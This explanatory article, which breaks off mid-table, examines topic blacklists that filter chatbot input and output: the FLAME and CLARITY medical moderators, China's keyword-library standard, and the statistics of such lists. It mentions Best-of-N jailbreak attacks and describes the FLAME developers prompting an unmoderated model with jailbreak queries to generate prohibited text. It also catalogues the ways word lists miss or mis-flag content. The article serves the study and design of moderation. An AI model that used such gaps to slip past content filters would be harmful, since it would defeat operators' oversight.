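# Topic blacklists for moderating language-model output, and what their F1 scores show

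## What is a topic blacklist, and who uses one on chatbot output?

A topic blacklist is a set of banned words and phrases, grouped under prohibited subjects. A program searches each message for these entries and flags any message that contains at least one. Some developers use a nested blacklist, which has subjects at the top, narrower sub-subjects below them, and the phrases at the bottom. Chinese messaging services such as TOM-Skype and WeChat filtered conversations by keyword years before people could chat with language models, according to Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*.

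Developers now also apply topic blacklists to what chatbots write. A medical assistant on a Russian telehealth platform has one, and its makers report that the list has an F1 score of about 0.95, where 1 means no mistakes. A Chinese national standard sets a minimum size for such lists and a schedule for updating them. Word matching is crude compared with the models whose output it checks, so a score that high raises the question of what it measures.

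### Checking the answer as well as the question

Moderating a chatbot means deciding whether each message gets through. Input moderation checks the user's message before the model answers it, and output moderation checks the model's reply, either before the user sees any of it or as it arrives. When a check flags something, the service typically shows a fixed refusal instead or suggests a change of subject.

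Checking only the input misses a lot, because an innocent question can get a bad answer. *ExpGuard* (2026), which presents a moderation model for specialised fields, gives an example in which the user's prompt is safe but the reply insults the user. In another example, the user asks for something that would violate a person's privacy and the chatbot declines, so only the question should be flagged.

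In March 2025, Ablove and colleagues tested five live chatbot services, Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen, with 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English and two forms of written Chinese. All five services blocked some messages at the input and some at the output. When the researchers asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", its server sent back a short, correct answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen then showed a content warning instead. The question had passed the input check, but something in the answer, presumably the name, failed the output check.

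Deliberate attacks are the other reason to check output. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a model's restrictions, and in the Best-of-N attack the attacker keeps sampling until one attempt succeeds. Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues (2025), in *FLAME*, cite success rates of 80% or more for that attack against popular models, and they argue for checking the answer instead of the question. This seems at least partly sensible, because a question can be disguised in endless ways, but a useful answer usually has to discuss the forbidden topic in fairly plain words.

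Chatbots send their replies in pieces, so a service that checks output must either hold the text back or risk withdrawing it midway. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi sometimes showed part of a reply and then deleted it, but by then the text had already reached the user's computer (for DeepSeek and Qwen, nearly all of it). Output blocks were also inconsistent. Four of the five services blocked the same questions at the input every time, but of the queries that ever triggered an output block, only about one in twelve did so on all five tries. A model words its answer differently on each run, so the filter checks different text each time.

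### Banned subjects and harmful content

A filter can block harmful content, or it can block a subject whether or not it is harmful. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells tools for both. Its "content filters" cover predefined categories of harm, such as hate, while its "denied topics" are subjects that a customer finds undesirable in its own application. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* gives the example of a bank that wants its assistant to avoid investment advice and cryptocurrencies, even though investment advice is not harmful in itself.

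Bakulin and colleagues built a blacklist for a medical assistant both to block harmful content and to keep the assistant on topic. They banned terrorism, extremism and violence. They also banned cooking, programming and esotericism, which are unrelated to medicine, so the filter prohibits harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. They banned political discussion because it is socially sensitive and subject to legal restrictions.

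The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a harm-based moderation model whose "Politically Sensitive Topics" category covers the deliberate creation or spread of demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. An accurate election summary would be allowed under that definition but blocked by a blanket ban on politics. Qwen3Guard also has a "controversial" label, between "safe" and "unsafe", for content whose harmfulness depends on context. Subject bans have ambiguous cases too, even though a message's subject seems not to depend on who reads it, because a message can use a subject's words without being about that subject. Bakulin and colleagues mention "alcohol" and "drug", which doctors need but which also appear in conversations that a medical service would rather not have.

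### Four outcomes and four rates

Whatever its aim, a filter outputs 0 to let a message through or 1 to flag it, a task called binary classification. To score the filter, someone has to read the messages, decide which ones are prohibited, and compare those decisions with the filter's. The table below shows this comparison for 100 invented messages. "Harmless" here means "not prohibited", so in a medical chat the soup recipe goes in the top row.

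| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 3 | 87 | 90 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

Recall is the share of prohibited messages that the filter flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 3 of 90, or about 3.3%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are prohibited, here 9 of 12, or 75%. The base rate is the share of all messages that are prohibited, here 10 of 100, and is a property of the traffic, not the filter.

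Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse because both depend on the same three wrongly flagged messages, but they divide by different totals. A user who sends a harmless message has about a 1 in 30 chance of being wrongly blocked, which sounds tolerable, but an employee who reviews the flagged messages finds that one in four should not be there, which sounds much worse. The share of all decisions that are correct, 96 of 100, is not much help, since a filter that never flagged anything would still get 90 right. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is about 0.82 in this example.

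The main alternative to a word list for producing such a table is a learned classifier, which developers train on labelled examples to sort new text into classes. A guard model is a learned classifier, usually a language model, that checks a chatbot's inputs or outputs. Microsoft runs both the prompt and the reply through an ensemble of classification models. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, takes a conversation and a list of unsafe categories and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", along with any violated categories. *DynaGuard* (2025) reproduces Llama Guard's instructions, which include the category "Specialized Advice". That category is unsuitable for an assistant whose job is to give such advice. DynaGuard's own guard model takes rules written by the customer.

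Commercial services offer lists and classifiers side by side. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes an exact-match filter for prompts and replies, and suggests using it for profanity and competitors' names. Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* shows customers how to attach a custom list to a chatbot. With a list, anyone can look up which entry caused a block, which is much harder to do with a trained model.

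### The moderator in CLARITY

CLARITY, short for Clinical Assistant for Routing, Inference and Triage, asks patients about their symptoms, proposes possible diagnoses and recommends a specialist. *CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and its trials on a nationwide Russian telehealth platform that connects hospitals. Most of the authors work at AIRI, a Russian research institute, and SberHealth, the health business of the banking and technology group Sber, supported the project. Sber's language model GigaChat writes the replies. Real patients encountered its topic blacklist in two pilots, the first covering 1,534 consultations at the end of 2024 and the second covering 55,856 dialogues.

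CLARITY uses a finite state machine, rather than the language model, to control the course of the conversation. The machine is a fixed set of stages with rules for moving between them. The six stages are greeting, collecting information, diagnosis and referral, free dialogue, emergency and moderation. Separate small services supply the machine with decisions. One of them, the moderator, checks both user requests and model replies for prohibited topics.

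Shaposhnikov and colleagues give two reasons for adding a second moderator to GigaChat, which already has its own. The assistant has to limit sensitive topics, aggression and hatred in conversation, and default moderation systems often cannot handle medical data because of compliance requirements. They don't elaborate on these requirements, which are probably privacy rules that restrict where a patient's words can be sent. If so, a filter that runs inside the hospital platform would be appealing, even if it is simple.

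The moderator uses a nested blacklist of prohibited words for each topic. Its developers treat moderation as binary classification and score it by F1. *FLAME* is the better source for the mechanics because it explains the matching algorithm for a medical blacklist in detail. Six of its seven authors also co-wrote the CLARITY paper.

CLARITY also contains a learned classifier, so its developers did not choose a blacklist on principle. The system's emergency detector, which decides whether a patient needs urgent care, combines word statistics, markers for critical words and the language model's output into a score, and raises an alarm when that score passes a threshold. The clinical stakeholders wanted a false-positive rate below 2%, because every alarm goes to an on-call physician and may send out an ambulance. At that setting, the detector has a precision of 72% and a recall of 49%. It misses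 about half of the emergencies in the test set, and the developers rely on a standard questionnaire about warning signs to catch the rest. As is usual in such systems, a lower threshold would find more emergencies but raise more false alarms. A blacklist has no such threshold, so its owner has to add or delete entries to shift the balance.

Shaposhnikov and colleagues illustrate the moderator with a dialogue they label "Safety". The patient asks who is speaking, and CLARITY says it is a neural network model that can assist with medical questions. The patient then asks for help with algorithms in Python. CLARITY replies that it didn't understand and asks for more specific information or a different wording. When the patient asks what it can help with, it offers health consultations and asks about symptoms.

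"Safety" here means keeping to the subject. The Python request is harmless but prohibited as off topic, like the soup recipe. CLARITY responds as if it had not understood the request, without telling the patient that programming is off limits. That may be adequate for someone who wanted free coding help, but a patient whose medical question happened to contain a banned phrase would presumably rephrase it and try again without knowing which words to avoid.

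### Keyword libraries in China's standard

CLARITY's list is one team's design decision, but in China, national guidance for the whole industry includes the use of keyword lists. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly concerns public services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, and lists 31 types of safety risk in training data and generated content.

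An appendix on assessment methods describes the "keyword library" that a provider should build and update at least once a week. The library should hold at least 10,000 entries and has to cover 17 of the 31 risks. Eight of these are violations of "socialist core values", among them incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false and harmful information, and each needs at least 200 keywords. The other nine are forms of discrimination, by ethnicity, belief, gender, age and so on, and each needs at least 100. These minimums add up to only 2,500 entries. The provider chooses the remaining three quarters of the library, so two compliant libraries could have quite different contents. Commercial violations and infringements of personal rights, which make up most of the other risks, have no keyword quota. The standard relies on classification models for those, and the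 models should cover all 31 risks.

The standard's main text lists keywords as one way to clean training data and one way to detect illegal or "unhealthy" input from users. Its most explicit provision for using keywords on output covers models that run on the user's own device. These products must include a security module that reviews generated content with "technologies such as keyword libraries", and the device must update the library regularly when it is online. The standard doesn't say why it singles out devices, but a keyword list is small and works without a server connection, which would suit a phone.

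The same appendix sets a test for refusals. The provider compiles one bank of at least 500 questions that the model must refuse and another of at least 500 that it must not refuse. The second bank has to cover sensitive subjects: China's political system, beliefs, history and heroic martyrs, along with gender, age and health. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each bank and check the answers by hand. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions from the first bank and at most 5% of those from the second. If a refusal counts as a flag, the thresholds are a minimum recall of 95% and a maximum false-positive rate of 5%. They apply to the model's own behaviour, so a pass doesn't show how well the keyword library performs.

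One provision of the Chinese standard, like CLARITY, treats off-topic subjects as a kind of prohibited content for specialised chatbots. A model for a specialised field need not answer questions on other subjects, but the bank of questions it must refuse then has to include those subjects.

Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeking* explains that "GB" marks a mandatory national standard and "GB/T" a recommended one. Under Article 2 of China's Standardization Law, in the English text from AppInChina, mandatory standards "must be implemented", while the state "encourages adoption" of recommended ones. The appendix with the keyword quotas and refusal thresholds is even less binding, because the standard marks it "for reference". The provisions on user input and on-device models are in the main text, which uses "shall".

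Companies may feel they have little choice, though. Bit Wise, in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, a guide to the May 2024 draft, judged that the draft was not legally binding but might become so in practice. Developers applying for a licence submit their keyword blocking list to the authorities, who also run their own tests. Bit Wise also reports that NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, advises aiming for a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of the draft's 95%, because provincial regulators often demand more than the written figure.

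Measurements by Ablove and colleagues suggest that keyword filtering was already routine before the standard took effect. Every query that a service blocked at the input contained at least one combination of keywords that triggered the filter by itself. A blacklist would produce this pattern, though a learned classifier might too. It is harder to tell which method the output filters used, because their reactions varied from run to run along with the answers.

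## How does the list decide whether a message is prohibited?

FLAME, the filter that Bakulin and colleagues built for a Russian-language medical assistant, decides whether a message is prohibited solely by matching its phrases against a list. The developers use a language model to help compile the list beforehand, but no neural network runs while the filter checks a message.

### The matching rule

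FLAME starts by reducing each word to its normal form, the form that a dictionary would list, so that "hurts" and "hurting" both become "hurt". It then cuts the message into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, for n = 1, 2 and 3. Two free software libraries do this work, pymorphy3 for the normal forms and nltk for the cutting. Finally, the program looks for each n-gram in the set of banned ones. Bakulin and colleagues express the rule as a formula, which comes to this when written out for three lengths:

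σ(r) = 1 if χ(S(r,1), T) + χ(S(r,2), T) + χ(S(r,3), T) > 0, and σ(r) = 0 otherwise.

Here r is the message, S(r,n) is the collection of its n-grams, and T is the set of all banned n-grams. χ compares S(r,n) with T by exact match. In an appendix on another part of CLARITY, Shaposhnikov and colleagues use χ for a function that is 1 if two collections share an item and 0 if they don't. If χ means the same here, the sum counts the values of n that produce a match, and any sum above zero flags the message.

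The invented list below has two subjects and six entries, all in normal form.

| Subject | Entries |
|---|---|
| Programming | in python; sort list; write a function |
| Politics | election; vote for; head of state |

"My stomach hurts", an example from the FLAME paper, becomes "i", "stomach" and "hurt". These form six n-grams: the three single words, "i stomach", "stomach hurt" and "i stomach hurt". None of them is on the list, so the sum is 0 and the message passes. A longer message, "This function sorts lists in Python", has fifteen n-grams.

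| n | N-grams in the message | Matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | this; function; sort; list; in; python | none |
| 2 | this function; function sort; sort list; list in; in python | sort list; in python |
| 3 | this function sort; function sort list; sort list in; list in python | none |

The sum is 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so the filter flags the message. Either match would have been enough by itself. The list contains "in python" but not "python", so a patient's message that reads "A python bit me" gets through.

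Normal forms matter more in Russian than in English because Russian words take many more endings. *Morphological Analyzer and Generator for Russian and Ukrainian Languages* (Korobov, 2015) describes pymorphy2, the predecessor of FLAME's tool. Its Russian dictionary has about 5 million word forms for some 390,000 dictionary words, or roughly 13 forms each. Without normal forms, a list would need a separate entry for every form of a banned word, and even more entries for a phrase. The tool can also guess the normal form of a word that is not in its dictionary, for example from the last few letters, so the list can cover new slang.

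Pymorphy2 analyses one word at a time, which is the weak point of this method. The Russian form "stali" can belong to "steel" or to "become", and only the neighbouring words show which. The tool ranks the possible readings by probability and, as Korobov explains, leaves the choice to the programmer. If the programmer makes the obvious choice and always takes the most probable reading, the list would miss some forms of a banned word because they would be converted to a different word. Some forms of a harmless word might also be converted to a banned one.

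### Whole words and parts of words

Substring matching looks for a banned string of letters anywhere in the text, even inside a longer word. In April 1996, the internet provider AOL used it in a profanity filter that prevented people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts, because the second to fifth letters of the town's name spell an obscene word. Such false alarms have since been called the Scunthorpe problem. Another filter caught e-mails from a man whose job title was "software specialist", because "specialist" contains "Cialis", an erectile dysfunction drug often advertised in spam. An English-language medical assistant that banned the drug's name this way could not refer anyone to a specialist, which is one of CLARITY's main jobs.

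FLAME compares whole words, so it doesn't block unrelated words that happen to contain an entry, but it needs a longer list. With substring matching, the single entry "elect" would find "election", "elections", "electoral" and "electorate". Whole-word matching on normal forms treats "elections" as "election" but needs separate entries for "electoral" and "electorate". As a substring, "elect" would also block "electrocardiogram", so a medical service should probably accept the extra entries.

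Whole-word matching is harder in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. A program must either estimate where each word begins and ends or search the raw characters. In July 2011, after rumours that the former leader Jiang Zemin had died, Chinese web searches for the name "Jiang" stopped working. The same character means "river" and is part of the Chinese name of the Yangtze, so searches for the Yangtze failed too. Splitting the text into words would have allowed searches for the Yangtze but still blocked searches for "river".

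No matching method can separate two meanings of the same word. In 2006, a man in Manchester discovered that a filter had blocked his e-mails to the local council about a planning application because he had used "erection" to mean a building.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule uses only the text of a single message and the list, so nothing else that a human reader would consider affects the result.

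Negating a sentence doesn't change the result. "I want to discuss the election" and "I don't want to discuss the election" both contain "election", so both get a 1. More generally, adding words before or after a banned phrase never clears a message, because the phrase is still there. Added words can clear a message only if they split the phrase. For example, "sort the lists" passes the invented list above because "the" separates "sort" from "list".

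The filter also flags a listed phrase when the writer is quoting it. If a patient reports that voices keep telling her to "vote for" a dead man, the filter classifies her message as political, even though she is describing a symptom.

The formula also doesn't account for who is speaking. If CLARITY's moderator uses the same list for patients' messages and the model's replies, a reply such as "I can't discuss the election" would trigger the filter even though it declines the topic. CLARITY answered the request for help with Python by saying that it didn't understand, which names no subject and so wouldn't match a list. Whether the developers had this in mind is unclear.

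Finally, the longest entry is three words long, so the list can miss a message that is political only as a whole. "Two men are standing on Sunday. Which one would be better for pensioners?" is plainly about an election, but none of its one-, two- or three-word pieces is political by itself. The list also can't detect meaning that builds up over several messages, since r is a single message. Sentence boundaries can also produce false matches. If a program discards punctuation before it cuts the text, "I went to vote. For two days now my back has hurt" contains the banned phrase "vote for". Cutting each sentence separately would prevent this.

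### What nesting adds

In FLAME's formula, T is one flat set. A nested blacklist keeps a separate set for each subject, and a message gets a 1 if it matches at least one set that is switched on. When every subject is switched on, the blacklist would flag the same messages if its sets were merged into one.

Grouping the banned phrases by subject makes the filter easier to manage. A hospital that hires dieticians could switch off the ban on cooking without changing the other subjects. If the program stores the subject next to each phrase, it can report both, for example "Programming: in python", and the chatbot can give a different answer for each subject, such as a polite "I only handle medical questions" for programming. However, a phrase listed under two subjects stays banned if only one of them is switched off.

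These benefits depend on how much the software reveals. AIRI, the institute behind FLAME, includes it in a framework for building assistants out of several language-model agents. The documentation names four separate lists:

- "black", for politics, religion and controversial personalities
- "greet", for greetings
- "receipt", for prescription medications
- "child", for children

A developer chooses one list for each check and gets back only "true" or "false", not the phrase that matched. Politics and religion share a list, so a developer who wanted to allow one and ban the other would have to split it. Developers can evidently also use the matcher to recognise ordinary topics, such as greetings.

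### Is CLARITY's moderator FLAME?

Shaposhnikov and colleagues don't publish the topics, levels or phrases of CLARITY's nested list. The moderator is probably FLAME or a closely related system, but that is an inference.

The evidence for it is fairly strong. The two papers share six authors, and both describe a filter for a Russian medical assistant and involve the language model GigaChat. The filters' scores are also nearly the same. FLAME has an F1 of 94.7% and a false-positive rate of 1.38%, while CLARITY's moderator has an F1 of 0.95 and a false-positive rate below 1.5%. AIRI also lists SberHealth and SberMedAI among the organisations that use FLAME. SberHealth supported the CLARITY project, and one of CLARITY's authors works at SberMedAI.

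However, the CLARITY paper does not cite FLAME. It reports a test set of 10,000 messages, while the FLAME paper reports 9,178, and it describes a nested list, while the FLAME paper describes a flat set. The filter in the CLARITY paper could be a later version of FLAME with its entries sorted by topic, or a separate filter that the same people built in the same way. Either would explain all of these differences.

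Outsiders cannot settle the question by inspecting the phrases. PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, offers FLAME's matching program for download as *mmar-flame*, but the source file is only 2.8 kilobytes. The full list has about 100,000 entries and would need hundreds of times as much space.

### Adding and deleting entries

When a developer adds an entry to a list, every message that matched before still matches, and others may now match too. In symbols, if the set T is contained in a larger set T′, then σ with T is at most σ with T′ for every message. The number of flagged messages therefore cannot fall among either the prohibited messages or the harmless ones. Recall and the false-positive rate divide these counts by totals that don't depend on the list, so neither rate can fall when an entry is added or rise when one is deleted.

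Precision and F1 have no such guarantee, because precision divides by the number of flagged messages, which depends on the list. Suppose, in the earlier example of 100 messages, a new entry catches the one prohibited message that got through but also flags two more harmless ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| Precision | 75% | 67% |
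| F1 score | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Recall is now perfect, but the F1 score is slightly worse. A developer who reports that 500 new entries raised recall has therefore not shown that the list improved. Adding entries cannot lower recall, so the change in the false-positive rate is more informative. Similarly, a provider that pads its library to reach the Chinese standard's minimum of 10,000 keywords may catch more prohibited messages, but it will block at least as many harmless ones as before.

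Many changes to the list don't affect which messages it prohibits. If "python" is on the list, adding "in python" does nothing, because every message with the longer phrase already contains the shorter one. Deleting "in python" from the invented list would not allow the sentence about sorting lists either, because "sort list" would still match it.

A filter's operating point is the pair of recall and false-positive rate at which it runs. A plain list has no threshold like the emergency detector's, so its operating point moves only when someone changes the entries. Replacing the zero in FLAME's formula with a one would mean that a single match is no longer enough, but it would also let the sentence about Python through, because its two matches are both two words long and the sum is only 1.

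All this holds for a list that contains only bans. Administrators often add exceptions, as the New Zealand town of Whakatāne did in 2008 after the filter on its free wireless network blocked the town's name. Adding an exception can let blocked messages through, which can lower both rates.

### The cost of a check

FLAME's rule lets a program look up each of a message's n-grams in the list, which is faster than searching the message for each of 100,000 entries in turn. A message of two or more words has three n-grams per word, minus three in total, so a 1,000-word reply has only 2,997. The program can store the banned phrases in a hash table, which uses a number computed from each phrase to locate it in memory. Looking up an n-gram then takes about the same time whether the list has a hundred entries or a hundred thousand. Bakulin and colleagues don't name their data structure, but they report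 that checking time grows in proportion to the length of the text, as it would with a hash table.

The main alternative is the Aho–Corasick algorithm, published in 1975. It merges all the entries into one branching structure, reads the text once from left to right, and reports each match when it reaches the match's last letter. Entries can be any length, whereas FLAME's method would need more lookups for each extra word it allowed in a phrase. But Aho–Corasick usually works on letters, so it brings back the Scunthorpe problem unless the program also checks that each match starts and ends at a word boundary.

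In production, FLAME takes 2 to 5 milliseconds per message, with an average of 4.3, and uses a tenth of a processor core and 100 megabytes of memory. It probably spends most of that time converting words to their normal forms. Korobov reports that pymorphy2 processes tens of thousands of words per second with its optional faster code. At 20,000 words per second, an 80-word reply would take 4 milliseconds to normalise, while its 237 lookups in a hash table would take a small fraction of a millisecond. A patient would not notice either delay, since the part of CLARITY that chooses the next question takes 5 seconds on average.

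The rule also suits replies that arrive in pieces. Each new word completes at most three n-grams, so the program can check them immediately. It can stop at the first match because later words can't undo it. A service that holds back the last two words until the next one arrives could catch a three-word phrase before the user sees any of it.

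## How are the banned phrases chosen?

FLAME's matching rule is fixed, so what the filter catches depends on its roughly 100,000 entries. People are surprisingly bad at choosing entries by writing down the words that come to mind.

### Lists written by hand

King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, asked 43 people, mostly politics students at a selective college, to choose keywords for a set of 10,000 Twitter posts. The posts all contained the word "healthcare" and were written around the time of the US Supreme Court's decision on Obamacare. Participants had to list any keywords that would select the posts about Obamacare and leave out the others. They could look at a sample of the posts but not at other sources. The researchers then repeated the test with posts about the Boston Marathon bombings.

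The median list had 8 words for Obamacare and 7 for the bombings. Together the participants came up with 149 different words for Obamacare, so a typical list held about a twentieth of them. No two people wrote the same list, and 66% of the words for Obamacare and 59% of those for the bombings appeared on only one list. Yet almost all the words were plainly relevant once someone had named them.

A short list can still find most of the posts if it includes the most common words, so these counts don't measure recall. But the lists selected quite different posts. When King and colleagues scored the emotional tone of the posts that each list found for the bombings, some lists gave a very negative average and others a fairly positive one. The participants also had little reason to be thorough, and a professional moderator given a week would surely do better.

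More time may not fix the problem, though. Psychologists have found that seeing one word from a set helps people remember others, but seeing more than a few makes the rest harder to recall. People are much better at recognising a relevant word than at thinking of it. King and colleagues therefore propose having a program suggest words and a person choose among them. The user supplies some documents on the subject, and the program trains classifiers to tell them apart from a larger, mixed collection. If the classifiers mistake a document in the mixed collection for one of the user's, it is probably on the subject too. The program then ranks words by how well they separate these documents from the rest of the collection.

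In a test on the Boston bombings, the program suggested "prayforboston", "fbi" and "arrest", among others. It put "marathon" on the list of words that indicate a post is about something else, although a person writing a list from memory would probably have started with that word. The mixed collection included posts about Boston from the days before the attack, when people were presumably looking forward to the race.

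People who write keyword filters for their own use have similar trouble. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 non-programmers to imagine that they ran a YouTube channel and wanted to remove unwelcome comments. Each participant labelled 100 comments to keep or remove, then spent 15 minutes on each of three methods, which were writing keyword rules, labelling examples for a classifier, and describing the unwanted comments to a language model. The keyword rules had about the same precision as the descriptions, but their recall was 23 percentage points lower. One participant complained that to block 1,000 words, "I have to list all 1,000 words", while a language model needs only ten of them. Another could easily think of profanities but didn't know which words would catch violence. Some left out words because harmless comments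 used them too.

Recall of the keyword rules kept rising for the full 15 minutes, so the participants had not run out of words to add. Precision fell a little at first and then stayed flat. Participants mostly added rules for new kinds of unwanted content. They seldom made existing rules more specific, which they found more tiring.

A developer can check a handwritten list against labelled examples and keep adding words until it catches them all. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes such a list for removing documents about AI turning against people, including science fiction, from a language model's training data. The researchers wanted the list to catch all 230 of their labelled examples while removing less than 10% of the training data. It also caught many documents about science, software, biology and the military, and ordinary technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural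 networks" were among its most frequent triggers. Perfect recall on the 230 examples is weak evidence that the list would catch other documents of this type, because the researchers chose the words to catch those examples.

### Lists learned from labelled messages

If a developer has enough labelled messages, a program can choose the words by counting. Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos (2017), in *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation*, built a word list called LIST to compare with their neural networks. Their data were comments from Gazzetta, a Greek sports site, that moderators had accepted or rejected, and comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that paid online annotators had labelled for personal attacks or toxicity.

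LIST collects every word that occurs in more than 10 training comments, or more than 100 for the largest training set. Each word's score is the share of the comments containing it that moderators rejected. If 12 comments contain a word and moderators rejected 9 of them, the word scores 0.75. A new comment gets the score of its highest-scoring word. The lists had between 10,423 and 21,940 words, most of them harmless and with low scores.

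LIST becomes a topic blacklist once someone picks a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, for example, the filter flags a comment if its highest-scoring word is above 0.7, which is the same as banning every word that scores above 0.7. The owner of LIST can therefore change which words are banned by changing the threshold.

Pavlopoulos and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen rejected comment scores higher than a randomly chosen accepted one. Guessing would give 50% and a perfect ranking 100%. The table compares LIST with a recurrent neural network, which processes a comment word by word. For Gazzetta, both methods learned from 100,000 comments.

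| Test comments | LIST | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Gazzetta, moderators' original decisions | 61.6% | 75.1% |
| Gazzetta, new decisions by five annotators | 64.2% | 80.3% |
| Wikipedia, personal attacks | 92.9% | 97.7% |
| Wikipedia, toxicity | 94.0% | 98.4% |

The same recipe works well on Wikipedia and badly on Gazzetta, so a list's score on one collection of messages is a poor guide to its score on another. The gap may have several causes. The Wikipedia sets contain extra comments by banned users, added on purpose, so many of the attacks may be blatant and easy for a list to catch. Gazzetta's comments are what its readers actually posted, and they are shorter. Greek words also have many endings, and LIST apparently counts each form separately, which would leave fewer examples of each.

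Scoring a comment by its worst word also makes LIST sensitive to chance. Moderators rejected about 32% of the 100,000 Gazzetta comments. If a word is unrelated to rejection and occurs in 11 comments, there is about a 1 in 150 chance that moderators rejected at least 8 of them, which would give the word a score of at least 0.73. With 16,864 words on the list, dozens could score this high by chance, and every comment containing one of them would also score at least 0.73.

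### How FLAME gets its phrases

Bakulin and colleagues had no large collection of labelled prohibited messages to learn from, so they had a language model write some. Their method has five steps:

1. They choose the prohibited topics and write example queries for each one, with a jailbreak attempt in every query.
2. They send these to GigaChat Max, without its usual moderation, and it writes messages on each topic.
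3. A program cuts the messages into n-grams, in the same way as the finished filter does, and pools them.
4. The program drops n-grams that are rare or short.
5. It checks the remaining candidates against 20,000 harmless messages and deletes every candidate that causes a false alarm on any of them.

The process takes a few hours on one ordinary processor, not counting the calls to the language model. In the paper's outline, the program generates 30 variations on each topic and then "semantic neighbours", presumably messages with similar meanings, with the number set to 20. If that means 20 for each variation, the program generates 600 neighbours per topic.

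The second step avoids the problem that King and colleagues found. A person might think of eight words for cooking, but a language model that writes hundreds of messages about cooking will use most of the common ones without anyone having to recall them. The model has to be unmoderated because a moderated one would refuse many of the requests, and the list would fill up with phrases from refusals. Bakulin and colleagues acknowledge that developers can't always get access to an unmoderated model. They also advise building a separate list for each chatbot, since the phrases depend on which model wrote them.

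However, a message about cooking is mostly made of ordinary words. "You will need", "for ten minutes" and "every day" would all be common in the generated messages, and the first four steps don't separate them from "simmer" or "puff pastry". The fifth step, pruning, does. It also settles the cases that a human editor would find hardest. Bakulin and colleagues call the balance between filtering and usefulness their main challenge, with words like "alcohol" and "drug" in mind. If the harmless messages come from medical conversations, at least one of the 20,000 will almost certainly mention alcohol, and the program will delete the word from the list. A narrower phrase such as "brew alcohol" can stay if no harmless message contains it.

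The developers therefore set the balance mainly by choosing which harmless messages to use for pruning. If they pruned the same candidate phrases using conversations about car repairs, "alcohol" might well stay on the list, and the medical assistant would then block patients who asked whether they could drink alcohol while taking antibiotics.

### "And" or "or"

The description of the fourth step is inconsistent. Bakulin and colleagues write that they removed "all non-frequent or short" n-grams, so a phrase has to be both frequent and long enough to stay. Their formula joins the two conditions with "or":

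T = {g : μ(g) > 5 or |g| > 4}

Here μ(g) is the number of times phrase g occurs in the generated messages, and |g| is its length. The length must be in characters, because no phrase has more than three words. According to the formula, a phrase stays if it is frequent or long enough. The invented candidates below show the difference.

| Candidate | Occurrences | Characters | Rule in the text | Rule in the formula |
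|---|---|---|---|---|
| python | 40 | 6 | keep | keep |
| code | 40 | 4 | drop | keep |
| neighbour ask yesterday | 1 | 23 | drop | keep |
| gpu | 2 | 3 | drop | drop |

Long, rare phrases matter much more than short, frequent words like "code", most of which pruning would remove anyway. Nearly every run of two or three words is longer than four characters, so the formula would make almost everything the language model wrote a candidate, including accidental phrases like "neighbour ask yesterday". Pruning would remove only the accidental phrases that also appear in the harmless messages, and the rest would stay on the list and cause occasional false alarms.

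The rule in the text makes more sense, and the "or" in the formula is probably a mistake. Readers can't check this against the size of the finished list, because Bakulin and colleagues don't say how many topics they used or how many candidates they had before pruning. Anyone who rebuilds the filter from the paper has to choose between the two rules, which could produce very different lists.

### Why a pruned list still has false alarms

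A pruned list raises no false alarms on the messages its developers used for pruning, because they deleted every phrase that caused one. It will still raise some on new messages, and developers can estimate how many.

Let C be the set of candidate phrases and x₁, …, xₙ the harmless messages used for pruning. The finished list contains the phrases in C that occur in none of these n messages. A new harmless message, xₙ₊₁, therefore causes a false alarm if it contains a candidate phrase that none of the other n messages contains.

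Now suppose that all n + 1 messages come independently from the same source. The new message is then special only because the developers didn't have it when they pruned the list. Any of the n + 1 messages could equally well have been the one they didn't have. The chance that the new message contains a candidate phrase found in none of the others is therefore the same as for any other message in the group, which gives

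expected false-positive rate = E[Uₙ₊₁] / (n + 1),

where Uₘ is the number of messages, out of m, that contain at least one candidate phrase unique to them, and E stands for the average over all the samples that the source could have produced.

The developers don't have the new message, but they can count the same thing in the n pruning messages they do have. Their estimate is Uₙ / n, the share of these messages with a candidate phrase that no other pruning message contains. They have to do this count before deleting any candidates.

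This is a version of the Good–Turing estimator, which statisticians use to estimate the chance that the next item in a sample will be of an unseen kind. The usual estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of items. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, derives it by leaving out each item in turn and checking whether its kind appears among the others. It is missing from the others only if it occurs once in the whole sample. Hsu notes that the result is unbiased for a sample with one item fewer. For FLAME, that means a list pruned on 19,999 messages instead of 20,000, which is a negligible difference.

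The following example has seven candidate phrases: "alcohol", "bomb", "drug", "election", "knife", "python" and "recipe". It also has ten harmless messages, five of which contain no candidate phrase. The table shows the other five.

| Message | Candidate phrases | Found in no other message |
|---|---|---|
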